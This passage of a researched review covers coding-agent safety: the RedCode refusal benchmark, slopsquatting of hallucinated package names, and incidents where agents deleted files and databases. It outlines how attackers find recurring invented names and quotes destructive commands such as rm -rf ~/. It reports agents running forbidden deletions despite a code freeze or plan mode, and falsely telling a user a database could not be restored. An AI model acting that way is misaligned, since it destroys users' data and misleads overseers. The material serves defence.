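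The main part of RedCode has 4,050 cases. The researchers took 25 risky scenarios from earlier tests and a standard list of software weaknesses, and prepared 30 Python programs for each. They translated the programs for 20 of the scenarios into Bash, a language for shell commands, for a total of 1,350 programs. Each program counts as three cases because it appears as code, as a short summary in English and as a longer description of the steps. The researchers also wrote 160 prompts that ask for malware, which belong to the study of misuse.

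Guo and colleagues tested 19 agents built on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. Most of the agents seldom refused risky operations and often carried them out. They refused operations that plainly threatened the system, such as deleting an important file, more often than they refused to run buggy code. They also refused requests written in code more often than requests written in English. A safety warning in the prompt helped somewhat, but the agents still carried out many risky operations.

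The result for buggy code matters most for stored functions. Running a weak encryption function once in a container harms nobody, but if an agent stores it and later uses it to protect passwords, all of them could be exposed.

RedCode's requests explicitly call for risky operations, unlike the requests behind most accidents. A basic case gives the agent a risky program and tells it to run it. In the English versions, the agent writes the code, but the user still specifies the risky operation. Guo and colleagues write that their queries "can be considered as an attack on the agent". A good score therefore shows that an agent recognizes and refuses dangerous requests, but not that it will avoid choosing a dangerous step itself when asked to do something ordinary, such as tidy a folder. Ordinary requests like that led to the accidents that Al Hasan and Biswas collected.

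Refusal is also a poor defence against harmful writes, the most common kind of file damage, because a coding agent has to write files. Of the user reports that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes, 44% involved writing to files, such as replacing real content with placeholders, and 39% involved deletion.

Researchers still use RedCode, mostly to measure refusal. Shao and colleagues gave its malware prompts to an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a much newer model, and it refused 99.4% of them. After the agent had accumulated notes from ordinary programming tasks, it refused only 54.4%, which suggests that even a high refusal rate may not last once an agent starts learning from its own work.

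### Later tests that begin with harmless requests

ToolEmu tested realistic requests with simulated tools, while RedCode used real machines but unrealistic requests. Newer tests concentrate on harm that follows from a harmless request. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) examines agents that operate a computer through its windows and menus as well as through commands. The harms it covers include permanently deleting a file, rearranging folders, running an unintended program and completing an unwanted purchase. Because the researchers searched for harmless instructions that would lead to such behaviour, their method can show that these instructions exist, but it can't show how often they lead to accidents in everyday use.

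*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) applies the same idea to coding agents. It rewords a task and checks whether an ordinary user could plausibly have written the new version. The user's goal must still be harmless, and any vagueness must be the kind found in normal communication. "Prepare the directory for a clean run" meets the standard, even though a careless agent might respond by emptying the directory. An instruction to delete every file there, including those the script did not create, fails because it explicitly requests the damage.

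The vague version is closer to a real accident but harder to score. A clean run might require the agent to remove only last night's temporary files, or last night's results as well, and reasonable users could disagree about which. Before a script can check the outcome, test writers have to decide which files the user would have wanted to keep. RedCode avoided this problem by using `/etc/passwd`, which hardly anyone would want an agent to delete.

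## Invented package names that attackers can register, 2023 to 2026

When a model gets a package name wrong, the harm depends on whether someone has registered that name, as the Excel package example showed. Attackers can find out in advance which wrong names models tend to produce.

A package hallucination is a model's reference to a software package that does not exist. Slopsquatting means registering a name that models tend to invent, so that anyone who installs it gets the registrant's code. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits the term to Seth Larson, a developer at the Python Software Foundation. In typosquatting, the older version of the trick, an attacker registers a misspelling of a popular package's name and waits for someone to type it by mistake.

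### From a wrong name to running code

For *Can you trust ChatGPT's package recommendations?* (June 2023), the security researcher Bar Lanyado put popular programming questions from the website Stack Overflow to GPT-3.5 and looked up every package that the answers told him to install. Of 201 questions about Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, more than 40 produced at least one name that nobody had published on npm. For Python, more than 80 of 227 questions produced a name missing from PyPI.

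One of the missing names was `arangodb`, which the model recommended for connecting a JavaScript program to the ArangoDB database. Lanyado published a package under that name, with a script that npm would run before installing it. He then asked a similar question as an ordinary user would, received the same recommendation and installed the package. His script sent the computer's name and a folder path to his server, but an attacker's script could have sent the user's access keys.

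In that test, a person read the answer and typed the command. An agent can do both steps itself, and it can get a package name wrong even when its code is right. For example, `import cv2` correctly loads OpenCV, an image-processing library, but the package that contains it is `opencv-python`. If the package is missing, Python reports that it has no module named `cv2`. The harness returns that message to the model, which may respond with `pip install cv2`, a command that requests a different package from the registry.

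The attacker doesn't need to contact the victim or tamper with the model. Publishing on PyPI and npm is free, so the main effort is finding out which names to register.

### How models arrive at plausible false names

A language model generates a package name as it does other text, by picking likely continuations piece by piece. It cannot check the registry unless it has a tool for looking names up. Package names also follow conventions, so many unused names look as likely as real ones.

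JavaScript projects often group their packages under a shared prefix called a scope. OpenTelemetry, a set of tools for monitoring software, uses `@opentelemetry/`. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reproduces an answer in which Claude Haiku 4.5 loaded three packages from this scope. Two of them, `sdk-metrics` and `exporter-metrics-otlp-http`, exist. The third, `exporter-trace-jaeger`, does not, although its name follows the same pattern as `exporter-metrics-otlp-http`. Attackers cannot register this name, because npm lets only the owner of a scope publish in it.

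Other false names combine parts of two real ones. `jscodeshift` is a tool from Facebook that rewrites JavaScript code, and `react-codemod` is a collection of such rewrites for React, a library for building web pages. A model produced `react-codeshift`, which sounds like a version of `jscodeshift` for React. This name had no scope, so anyone could have registered it.

Simple misspellings are less common. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, compared 76,489 invented Python names with the closest real name for each, counting the characters one would have to add, remove or replace. Only 13.4% were one or two changes away, while 48.6% needed six or more, so a filter designed for typing errors would miss most invented names. Of the names, 8.7% belonged to real JavaScript packages, meaning the model had given a valid name for the wrong language. Almost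 none belonged to packages that had once existed and since disappeared.

Spracklen and colleagues leave open why models invent package names. When an invented name resembles two real ones, the model may have merged them, but nobody has traced this merging inside a model. Churilov suggests that the invented names shared by several companies' models come from tutorials that refer to a package by an informal name or by the name used to import it. Models trained on the same web pages would learn the same mistake.

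### Why attackers want names that recur

An attacker benefits from registering an invented package name only if a model suggests it again to a later user. To measure how often names recur, Spracklen and colleagues reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented package, ten times each. In 43% of cases the same name appeared in all ten runs, and in 39% it never reappeared.

This split helps attackers, who can separate the stable names from the accidental ones by repeating each question a few times, then check the registry for stable names that are still unregistered. *PackMonitor* (2026) notes that attackers can do this at scale, without guessing how users might misspell a popular package. Churilov estimates that his survey of five models, with almost 200,000 replies, cost about $1,160 in fees to the model providers.

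Recurring names are also hard to remove by changing a model's settings. Spracklen and colleagues found that reducing the randomness of the output made models invent names somewhat less often, but restricting them to their most probable continuations made them do so slightly more often. The increase makes sense if the false name is the most probable continuation.

### An empty package with thousands of downloads

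Lanyado next wanted to know whether people would install an invented package outside a demonstration. While questioning four models for *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, published in March 2024, he came across the command `pip install huggingface-cli`. PyPI had no package called `huggingface-cli`. Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, had a command-line program with that name, but users got it by installing `huggingface_hub[cli]`.

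Lanyado uploaded an empty package named `huggingface-cli`. Automated scanners download almost everything new on PyPI, so he also uploaded a package with a nonsense name, `blabladsa123`, to estimate how many downloads came from scanners. He reported more than 30,000 authentic downloads of `huggingface-cli` in three months. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower figure, more than 15,000, and calls their cause unclear. According to a report by The Register in the AI Incident Database, Alibaba's installation instructions for GraphTranslator, one of its research projects, included a step to install `huggingface-cli`.

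Many of these users may never have asked a model. Someone who knew that the program was called `huggingface-cli` could easily guess the wrong package name, and someone following Alibaba's instructions would have found it there. The experiment still shows that a package with a wrong name can be installed thousands of times once the name is circulating, and that a large company can help spread it.

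### Measured rates in 2024 and 2026

Spracklen and colleagues ran the first large study of invented package names, using 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code from 16 models. Half of the prompts were questions from Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers checked every package name in the models' output against lists of the packages on PyPI and npm in January 2024.

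Spracklen and colleagues found that 19.7% of 2.23 million package mentions referred to packages that did not exist, under 205,474 different names. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models, all of them from OpenAI, and 21.7% for open models, whose weights anyone can download. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. Lanyado had earlier reported 24.2% for GPT-4 and 22.2% for GPT-3.5, several times what Spracklen and colleagues found for the same models. He had included questions about Go and .NET, which produced many invented names, so the choice of languages may explain part of the difference.

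Only 7% of the outputs in the 2024 study contained an explicit install command. For the rest, the researchers asked the model which packages its code or the original task required. This imitates a user who gets an error and asks what to install, but it also gives the model more chances to name a package that doesn't exist.

Churilov, an independent researcher, gave five newer models the same prompts in April 2026. In the fourth version of his paper, from November 2026, he replaced old package lists with repeated checks of the live registries, so this version supersedes the earlier ones. It counts a name as invented only if the package did not exist when the model produced the name. The study gives one rate for all mentions of packages and another for whole replies.

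| Model | Invented names among package mentions | Replies with at least one invented name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate in one column and the lowest in the other, mainly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts, and a reply without code cannot contain a false package name.

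On these figures, the newer models do about as well as the best commercial models of 2024. Churilov also concludes that the gap between open and commercial models has closed at the frontier, because DeepSeek V3.2, the one open model he tested, falls within the range of the others. But DeepSeek V3.2 is far larger than most of the open models in the 2024 study, so the result is weak evidence about the small models people run on their own computers, and Churilov makes no claim about them.

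The results from the two years are also less comparable than the shared prompts make them seem, because Churilov took names from install commands and import statements, whereas Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked the models for a list. Modules that come with a language, such as Python's `json`, can also inflate such counts, because they do not appear in any registry and can be mistaken for invented packages. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested eight small models and found that this mistake raised Python rates by up to 9.4 percentage points. Churilov excluded these modules and found that none had affected his results. He also excluded correct imports such as `cv2` when he could match them to a real package.

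His rates could still be too low, because the prompts had been public since January 2025 and the newer models may have been trained on them. The rates also come from single replies by models that, unlike an agent, could not query a registry, run the code or respond to a failed installation.

### From the average rate to the risk

An invented name is dangerous only if someone registers it. Churilov found 2,282 different invented names, and 25 of them (1.1%) had appeared on PyPI or npm within about six months. One of the 25 carried malware, which npm removed. Two others were empty, and the publisher of one described it as a reservation. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22, so their purpose is unknown. Researchers and companies also register such names to keep them away from attackers.

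If a company's programmers received 10,000 replies from models like these, about 220 to 340 replies (2.2% to 3.4%) would contain an invented package name. If people later registered 1% of those names, two or three replies would point to a package that installs, and not all of those packages would be malicious.

Names differ in how common they are and how likely they are to attract a registrant, but this calculation treats them all the same. All five models invented the same 104 names, which make up less than 5% of the different names in the study but 2,699 of its 6,363 invented mentions, or 42%. Each of these names came up about 26 times on average, compared with fewer than twice for the rest. An attacker who registered only ten average names from this shared group would match about 260 mentions, or roughly 13 for every 10,000 replies, several times the two or three in the first calculation.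 Registering the most common names would match even more.

Attackers cannot register some of the 104 invented names, because four belong to a scope that an organization owns and PyPI forbids certain names. Attackers do not seem to have focused on the others so far. Only one of the 104 was registered during the study, and its package was empty.

That result is more informative because the list of shared names had become public. Churilov sent it privately to PyPI's security team and the security company Socket, then published it by mistake the next day, and it stayed online for six months. He compared its names with similar ones that he had not published and found no increase in registrations. But the groups were so small that the study could reliably have detected only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10.5%.

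Churilov also found at least 23 names that the models still suggested after the registries had removed malware published under them. Thirteen of these were on npm, which had replaced each package with a harmless placeholder. Because the placeholders existed when the models replied, these thirteen names do not count towards the rates of invention. A survey of missing packages also misses any name that an attacker has already registered.

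There are still few reports of harm from invented package names. Al Hasan and Biswas found only one package hallucination among their 547 incidents, although users would be unlikely to notice or report a package that secretly copied their keys.

### A false name in agents' instructions

The rates above depend on a model inventing a name again for each new user. But somebody saved the invented name `react-codeshift` in a file, and agents could then use it without inventing it themselves.

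The file was a skill file, a set of written instructions that an agent loads for a certain kind of task. With skill files, unlike the stored functions described earlier, the agent reads the instructions and then decides what to run, but the instructions often include complete commands. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced the name to an October 17, 2025 change to the GitHub repository `wshobson/agents`. The change added 47 skills that a language model had written, apparently without human review. At least two included instructions to run `npx react-codeshift` to update old React code.

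`npx`, which comes with npm, downloads a package if the computer does not have it, then runs it. The command in the skill file could therefore do both. npm's later decision to block dependencies' installation scripts would not have helped, because `npx` runs the package itself. `npx` asks for confirmation before downloading a new package, but Eriksen expects agents and most people to agree.

Other people copied the repository. About 100 of the copies kept the file in the same place, one user put it into more than 30 projects, and someone translated it into Japanese. In one copy the command used `bunx`, a different program that fetches packages from the same registry. By January 14, 2026, when Eriksen claimed the name on npm with an empty package, the name appeared in 237 repositories, none of them a major project.

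Eriksen works for Aikido, which sells protection against malicious packages, and his evidence that agents were running the command is thin. The package had about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal for a new package because scanners and mirror sites fetch it. It had 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 downloads over the next five days. Packages that nobody uses usually drop to zero, so he concludes these twelve downloads came from agents following the skill. They could also have come from people who copied the command, or from a slow scanner.

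The spread of the file is well documented, however, and it weakens one reassuring finding from 2024. Spracklen and colleagues found that 81% of invented names were each produced by only one of the models they tested, which limits how many users an attacker can reach with each name. A name in a skill file reaches users of any model that follows the file's instructions. Updating the model that first produced the name would not remove it from copies of the file.

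### Agents that can look a name up

An agent can correct many invented names without any special defence, because the installation fails with an error message. But once an attacker has registered a name, the installation succeeds and the agent gets no sign of a mistake. An agent that keeps guessing after failed installations also has more chances to hit a registered name.

A model with access to the registry could look up when a package first appeared, who publishes it and whether it links to a known project. Churilov left agents out of his study partly because retrieving such information might eliminate invented names. Park's *Slopsquatting*, a report for the security company Trend Micro, evaluates coding agents that can search the web. An invented name is harder for such agents to detect once an attacker has registered it, because a search would then find the attacker's own page and description.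 To measure this safely, researchers could put harmless lookalikes in a private registry and count how often agents install them, since a count of missing packages would overlook names that attackers have already registered.

### Reducing inventions at the source

Spracklen and colleagues tried several ways to make models invent fewer package names. In one, they searched a database of popular packages before each question and added the most relevant ones to the prompt. This lowered the rate of invented names from 26.3% to 13.4% for CodeLlama, an open model from Meta, but only from 16.1% to 12.2% for DeepSeek Coder. Further training on valid answers lowered DeepSeek Coder's rate to 2.7%, but its score on a standard programming test fell from 51.4% to 25.3%.

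Djire and colleagues found that the same kind of retrieval helped in only 18 of 32 combinations of model and programming language. When they tested prompts that already contained made-up package names, the rate of invention rose by as much as 45 percentage points. They designed these prompts as attacks, but a carelessly written skill file can give a model a false name in much the same way.

Asking the model to check its own package suggestions takes fewer resources. Three of the four models that Spracklen and colleagues tested could tell real names from invented ones more than 75% of the time. CodeLlama, the fourth, classified most names as valid, so self-checking barely changed how often it suggested invented packages.

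### Checks before installation

The simplest check is to look up whether a package exists in the registry. In October 2025, whoever wrote the skill file could have caught `react-codeshift` this way, because no package had that name. From January 2026 the package existed, so it would have passed the same check. An existence check adds little for an agent about to install a package, because the installer already reports an error if the package doesn't exist.

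*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, August 2026) added a second check for package names that do exist. Its program extracts the package names from a model's code and looks each one up on PyPI. If the package exists, a classifier assesses it on ten features, such as the number of maintainers, a link to GitHub and similarity to popular names. If a package fails either check, the program prompts the model to try again, and after repeated failures it switches to a larger model.

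The system ended with code it classified as clean for 76% of 300 prompts, 105 of which were designed to provoke invented package names. The main model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The backup, Llama 3.3 70B, produced code classified as clean in only 14 of the 85 cases it received. The two models come from the same family and often invented the same packages. The retries also used higher randomness settings, which Spracklen and colleagues had found to make models invent packages more often.

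About half of the 179 names the detector flagged were already on PyPI, so checking only whether a package exists would have passed them. Raj and Sahu describe these as squats or low-quality lookalikes, but they did not audit them, and some look like false alarms. One is `haystack`, the former name of a project now published as `haystack-ai`. The most frequent, `pil`, accounts for 36 of the flags and is the name programs use to import Pillow, a widely used image library.

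The paper also reports that the share of prompts on which the main model gave up fell from 79% to 28.7%. Much of that drop came from fixes to the researchers' program, which had at first counted ordinary words and abbreviations as packages. A simple rule about maintainers and GitHub links could replace the classifier. An attacker could add a convincing link in a minute, and Raj and Sahu did not test attackers who try to look respectable. New legitimate packages may also look suspicious for months.

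A package's age is harder to fake. Lanyado advised programmers to check a package's publication date, and some installers can refuse releases younger than a set number of days. The delay gives scanners and registries time to find malware. A seven-day limit would have blocked installs of `react-codeshift` in the week after it appeared. But a slopsquatter can wait out the limit, because the name will still appear in the model's output or the skill file a month later. The attacker could also publish harmless code first and add the malware in a later release, so the installer should apply the limit to each version as well as to the package. The limit also delays urgent security fixes, unless someone makes an exception for them.

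A lockfile records the exact version of every package in a project, usually with a hash, a short code computed from the package's contents that changes if anyone alters them. When a build server installs strictly from this file, it can't pick up a package that the file doesn't list. But if an agent runs an ordinary install command with an invented name that an attacker has registered, the installer adds the attacker's package to the lockfile with a correct hash. A reviewer can see the new entry and question it before anyone merges the change, but the package may already have run on the programmer's machine. A one-off `npx` command doesn't normally change the project's lockfile.

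An approved list covers the first installation too. The company decides which packages its programmers and agents may install, and any other installation fails, even if the package is on the public registry. Installing `huggingface-cli` or `react-codeshift` would have failed unless somebody had added it to the list by mistake. Spracklen and colleagues consider a curated list more effective than an existence check, but they call it blunt and say it needs constant updating. It suits a team that uses the same few hundred packages better than a researcher who often needs obscure ones.

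The list also has to be stored where the agent cannot change it. If it is only an instruction in the prompt, or a setting in a file that the agent can edit, one command could direct the installer back to the public registry. A company can avoid this by running its own registry of approved packages and blocking the agent's network access to other registries. The person who approves additions should look for the package through the project's official website, since the name in the agent's request may be invented.

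## Deleted files and databases, 2025 and 2026

A mistaken deletion, unlike an invented package name, can do serious damage without anyone else's involvement, and it may finish before the user has read the command. Most of the well-known cases began with a request to clear a cache, tidy a folder or repair a program. The agent chose a reasonable step, but its command deleted files unrelated to the task.

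`rm`, the Unix command for deleting files, removes them at once instead of moving them to the Trash. With `-rf` it deletes whole folders without asking for confirmation, and `rmdir /s /q` does the same on Windows. Early in 2026 Nick Davidov, who runs a venture capital firm, asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general-purpose agent, to organize his wife's desktop, and gave it permission to delete only temporary Office files. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* reports that the agent deleted a folder with 15 years of family photographs, using commands that bypassed the Trash. Davidov recovered the photographs because Apple's iCloud still had copies.

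The evidence for many of these cases is a single user's post on GitHub, Reddit or a product forum. Some of the fullest summaries come from companies that sell related products, including Docker, which offers isolated machines for agents, and Adversa AI, which sells software for monitoring agents and published *Nine AI coding agent incidents that ended with deleted data* in August 2026. A logged command is good evidence of what ran, but an agent's later explanation of its mistake is much weaker evidence, because the model writes it from the text of the conversation and has no reliable record of why it produced the command.

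### Paths that expand too far

A shell rewrites a command before running it. It replaces `~` with the user's home directory, `*` with the names of all matching files, and a variable such as `$1` with its value. The program that deletes the files receives the rewritten version, which may differ greatly from the text that the model wrote and the user approved.

In December 2025 a developer asked Claude Code to clean up packages in an old project on a Mac. The agent ran this command:

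```
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

The first three names are folders in the project, but the fourth, `~/`, is the user's home directory. The command deleted the developer's documents, family photographs and Keychain, where macOS stores passwords. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's later analysis of the log, which described the `~/` as an accident. Nobody has established why the model added it.

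The same character caused a deletion in a different way that November. Claude Code had mistakenly created a folder named `~` and later tried to remove it with `rm -rf ~`. The shell replaced `~` with the path of the home directory before `rm` started. The command `rm -rf ./~` would have deleted only the stray folder. A user had already reported in August 2025 that Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, ran `rm -rf ~` on a Mac (fegome90-cmd, *Cursor AI Executes Destructive Command (‘rm -rf ~’) During Development Session*), so the error is not confined to one company's product.

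Developer Mike Wolak filed Claude Code issue 10077 on October 21, 2025. He was using WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows, and the agent had started a recursive deletion at the root, the top of the file system. His logs contain thousands of "Permission denied" messages for system folders such as `/bin` and `/etc`. The agent had inherited the permissions of Wolak's account, so the operating system protected the files that the account did not own and let the agent delete every file that the account owned.

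Wolak had left Claude Code's permission prompts on. According to Docker, he approved the command after the permission system failed to detect that it would expand destructively. Adversa AI adds that the log recorded the command's output but not the command, which makes it harder to establish why the deletion started at the root. Anthropic labelled the report a security bug.

A case from 2026 shows the expansion more clearly because the command survives. Udaya Kumar P L, who directs a project to make 3D records of inscriptions in Bengaluru, was using Claude Code with the model Fable 5 to clear an application's cache. The CyberSec Guru reproduces the command, which searched for cache folders and started a second shell to empty each one. The faulty part was this:

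```
sh -c "rm -rf \"$1\"/*" _ {}
```

The second shell was supposed to replace `$1` with the name of a cache folder. But the agent had put the instruction in double quotation marks, which let the first shell fill in `$1` before passing the instruction on. `$1` had no value there, so the second shell received `rm -rf ""/*`, a command to delete everything in the root directory. Single quotation marks would have kept `$1` intact until the second shell read it. The full command also discarded error messages, so a failed deletion would not have produced warnings like those in Wolak's logs.

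The agent ran the deletion as `www-data`, a restricted account for web servers. This would normally have limited the damage, but the agent was on a WSL2 system. According to Slight Future, WSL by default presents Windows files to Linux as writable by everyone, so the Linux permission check always passes and only Windows's own rules apply. A restricted Linux account may therefore offer little protection for Windows files on the same computer.

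Quotation marks also caused trouble on Windows itself. In November 2025 Google's coding agent Antigravity was trying to clear a cache several folders deep on a photographer's `D:` drive when it ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`, which deleted everything on the drive. Adversa AI attributes this to a path that contained spaces but had no quotation marks around it, since a shell treats an unquoted space as the end of a name. That can't be the whole explanation, because the path began `D:\ETSY 2025\` and cutting it at the first space would have left `D:\ETSY`. The agent had also nested one shell command inside another and lost the inner quotation marks, which may explain why the path was cut back to `d:\`.

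Another Windows user described a similar loss in *[Windows] Agent Shell*, a report on Cursor's forum. The agent's command was meant to delete a temporary folder but, by the user's account, wiped the root of the drive. The path in the command ended in a backslash immediately before the closing quotation mark. Some Windows programs read that combination as a literal quotation mark, so the path doesn't end where intended.

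A person who approves such commands has to predict what the shell will do with them, which even experienced programmers get wrong. A filter that searches the command's text for dangerous paths has the same problem. In the Bengaluru case, the text did not contain the root path by itself, because `/*` appeared only after the first shell had removed `$1`.

### A failed command read as success

In 2025, a user asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to reorganize a folder. The agent tried to create a new folder for the files. According to Adversa AI, that command failed, but the agent treated it as a success and went on to move the files to the folder that did not exist.

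On that Windows system, moving a file to a path that doesn't exist renames the file. Suppose the agent moves `a.txt`, `b.txt` and `c.txt` to `archive`, but no folder has that name. The first move renames `a.txt` to `archive`. The next two moves give `b.txt` and then `c.txt` the same name, each overwriting the previous file, so only the contents of `c.txt` remain. In the real case, too, one file survived, and the user never recovered the others, although the agent had not issued any delete commands.

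A command reports success or failure through an exit code, a number that is normally zero if everything worked. Adversa AI traces the error to the harness, which misread this number. The model then planned its next steps from false information, and it never listed the directory to check whether the new folder was there.

If the agent had checked that the folder existed immediately after trying to create it, it would have found the problem before moving anything. If it had checked after the first move, it could still have recovered that one file. If it had checked only at the end of the task, the user would only have found out sooner that the files were gone.

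### A stale picture of the files

An agent can read a folder correctly and then make that information out of date by changing the folder's contents. *Prevent Claude Code rm -rf Disasters*, by yurukusa, describes a case from April 2026 (Claude Code issue 49129) in which the agent moved a user's files into a subfolder and then deleted the parent folder. Both commands worked correctly, and the files would have survived if the agent had moved them outside the parent folder. The user lost about 1,500 files, or 50 gigabytes.

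An agent can also rely on an outdated document. Claude Code reads a file called `CLAUDE.md` for notes and instructions about a project. In one incident collected by Al Hasan and Biswas, the agent relied on a copy that was eight days old and did not examine the live website's code. It concluded that the login system was broken and proposed deleting working code and rebuilding the same features. The agent said it would have broken a working system and "would have done it confidently". The user reported this as a near miss.

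Al Hasan and Biswas recommend that agents check the current state of a project before any edit that could do serious damage. Such a check would probably have exposed the outdated notes. In issue 49129, though, a check at the start of the task would have shown the files in their original place. The agent needed to list the folder again after the move changed its contents, just before deleting it.

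### A test database and the live one

Programmers usually keep a copy of a database for testing, where a mistake does little harm. The test database and the live one often have the same tables and accept the same commands, so a script may be able to distinguish them only by the address it connects to.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out the agent of Replit, an online service for building and hosting programs. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nobody was supposed to change the running system. Fortune reported that the agent still deleted the live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database and said this should never have been possible.

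The agent told Lemkin that it had run commands without authorization and had "panicked" when its queries came back empty. Newspapers repeated the word, which explains little. Masad's account is more useful because it identifies a connection that should not have existed. The freeze was an instruction to the agent, so the database would still carry out any command with the right permissions. Replit responded by automatically separating development and production databases. It also announced a mode that would let users plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

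The agent also told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier state, but he tried anyway and recovered the data. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the claim if he had known then what he now knew about such tools.

A planning mode only helps if the program enforces it. In December 2025 a developer using Cursor's Plan Mode told the agent not to run anything. The agent acknowledged the instruction, then deleted about 70 files and stopped test processes on two remote machines. According to Adversa AI, a member of Cursor's staff confirmed a critical bug in how the mode enforced its limits. Lemkin's freeze had no enforcement mechanism and Cursor's failed, so both users were relying on the model to follow a written instruction.

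In July 2026, a developer let Claude Code, running Opus 5, work on a website connected to a live database. The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages changes to a database's structure. Prisma tests these changes by replaying them in a scratch database, called a shadow database, which it empties first. The agent mistakenly gave Prisma the live database's address for the shadow database, so Prisma, working as documented, emptied the live database.

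The model found the empty tables and reported the damage without being asked. According to the developer, this was a low-stakes test project, and everything was restored within hours. The agent could have made the same mistake just as easily on a site with paying customers. An agent whose session holds only the address of a test database cannot make this mistake, even if it misreads an option.

### A link into live data, September 2026

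A junction is a type of Windows folder that contains no files of its own and redirects any program that opens it to another folder on the computer. If `mirror\prices` is a junction to `project\prices`, the same files appear under both paths, and deleting them through the first also removes them from the second. Deleting only the junction does not delete the files.

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project through junctions like these. The post has since disappeared. Two TechRadar articles, *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* and *I broke something*, record much of its content but differ on how the script failed. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* only summarizes TechRadar, so everything below comes from one developer's account.

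The developer had software for analyzing historical stock-options data and wanted several parts repaired. The agent's instructions were to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the 11 jobs went smoothly.

The last job was to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing. The project's script for this, `build_mirror.py`, could not refresh an existing mirror in place, so the agent wrote a script to clear out the old one. That mirror held 7,332 files and 614 junctions, which linked to the developer's live files. Junctions avoid copying large amounts of data that a test only needs to read, but the files reached through them are the originals.

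The articles agree that the script went through the junctions and deleted what it found on the other side. One of them describes a safeguard that protected the junctions but not the folders beneath them. A script with that flaw might look like this simplified sketch, which is not the agent's code:

```python
for folder in all_folders_below("mirror"):
    if is_junction(folder):
        continue                # leave junctions alone
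    delete_files_in(folder)
```

The loop skips `mirror\prices` because it is a junction. But if the list of folders also includes `mirror\prices\2019`, the loop finds an ordinary folder there and deletes its files, which belong to the live project. The script should not have listed any folders behind the junction. A reviewer could easily miss this because the code does check for junctions.

The other article gives the simpler explanation that the agent did not recognize the junctions as pointers at all. The damage to the project's history fits the first explanation better. Git, the program that records a project's earlier versions, stores them in a folder named `.git`. The developer lost the contents of the `objects`, `refs` and `logs` folders inside it, but the index, a file directly in `.git`, survived. If the mirror's `.git` was a junction, a script with a safeguard like the one in the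 sketch would spare the index but empty the folders beside it. This remains an inference without the script itself.

The script deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, or roughly 540 a second, too fast for anyone to read its output and stop it in time to save much. Of those files, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror and 48,218 were live. Afterwards Git could still list thousands of filenames from its index, but it could not restore the files because their contents had been in `objects`. GitHub might have provided a second copy, but the developer admitted to not having used it properly.

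The agent reported the damage promptly and began its message by telling the developer to stop and read. Many Reddit commenters blamed the developer for having no backup. The missing backup made the loss permanent, but the developer had asked the agent to work only on copies, and the agent appears to have tried to comply. Every path the script deleted could have started with `mirror\`. In that case, a rule that allowed deletions only in the mirror would have approved them all unless it checked where each path led.

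yurukusa lists an earlier Claude Code report of the same mistake, issue 36339, in which `rm -rf` followed junctions and deleted a user's entire profile. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user reports that OpenAI's Codex deleted about 240 gigabytes outside the project it was working on. The user had moved the Downloads, Documents and Videos folders from the `C:` drive to `D:` and pointed Windows to the new locations. This may have caused the deletion, but a badly written path could also have caused it.

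### How the 547 incidents were counted

Famous cases are a poor guide to how agents usually delete things, because people share the most dramatic ones. Al Hasan and Biswas assembled a broader collection of 547 incidents from 16,586 GitHub issues. They first had three open-weight language models vote on which issues described a safety failure, which left 789. The first author and two other readers then manually removed installation problems, feature requests and ordinary bugs.

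The researchers classified the incidents by open coding, a method in which readers label what they find and merge similar labels as they go. The initial labels came from 185 research papers. The first author revised them while reading 118 of the issues, then trained the two other readers on 100 issues. To test their agreement with him, the two readers classified sets of 30 and 39 issues separately from him. Agreement was 0.93 and 1.00 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect. All three then worked through the remaining issues and discussed each disagreement until they agreed.

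The final scheme has 33 types of failure, and one incident can involve several. Al Hasan and Biswas found destructive operations in 134 incidents (24.5%). They define these as commands that permanently delete data, code or system files without authorization. Only violations of a user's instructions were more common, at 221 incidents. The two often occur together, as in the Replit case. Users reported data loss in 170 incidents, more than the number with destructive operations, partly because data loss includes corrupted files.

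The researchers rated severity from 1 to 5. A 4 means severe damage that takes a lot of manual work to repair, and a 5 means immediate, irreversible harm. They gave 176 incidents a 4 and 150 a 5, for a total of 326 high or critical cases.

In one of the incidents rated 5, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code over an eight-hour session and added 555 lines that did not work. The user said it had compromised 23 days of development. The agent kept replacing code that it was supposed to repair, and each replacement was an ordinary edit to a file it had permission to change. The loss did not involve path expansion or a misdirected link, and protection against commands such as `rm -rf ~` would not have helped.

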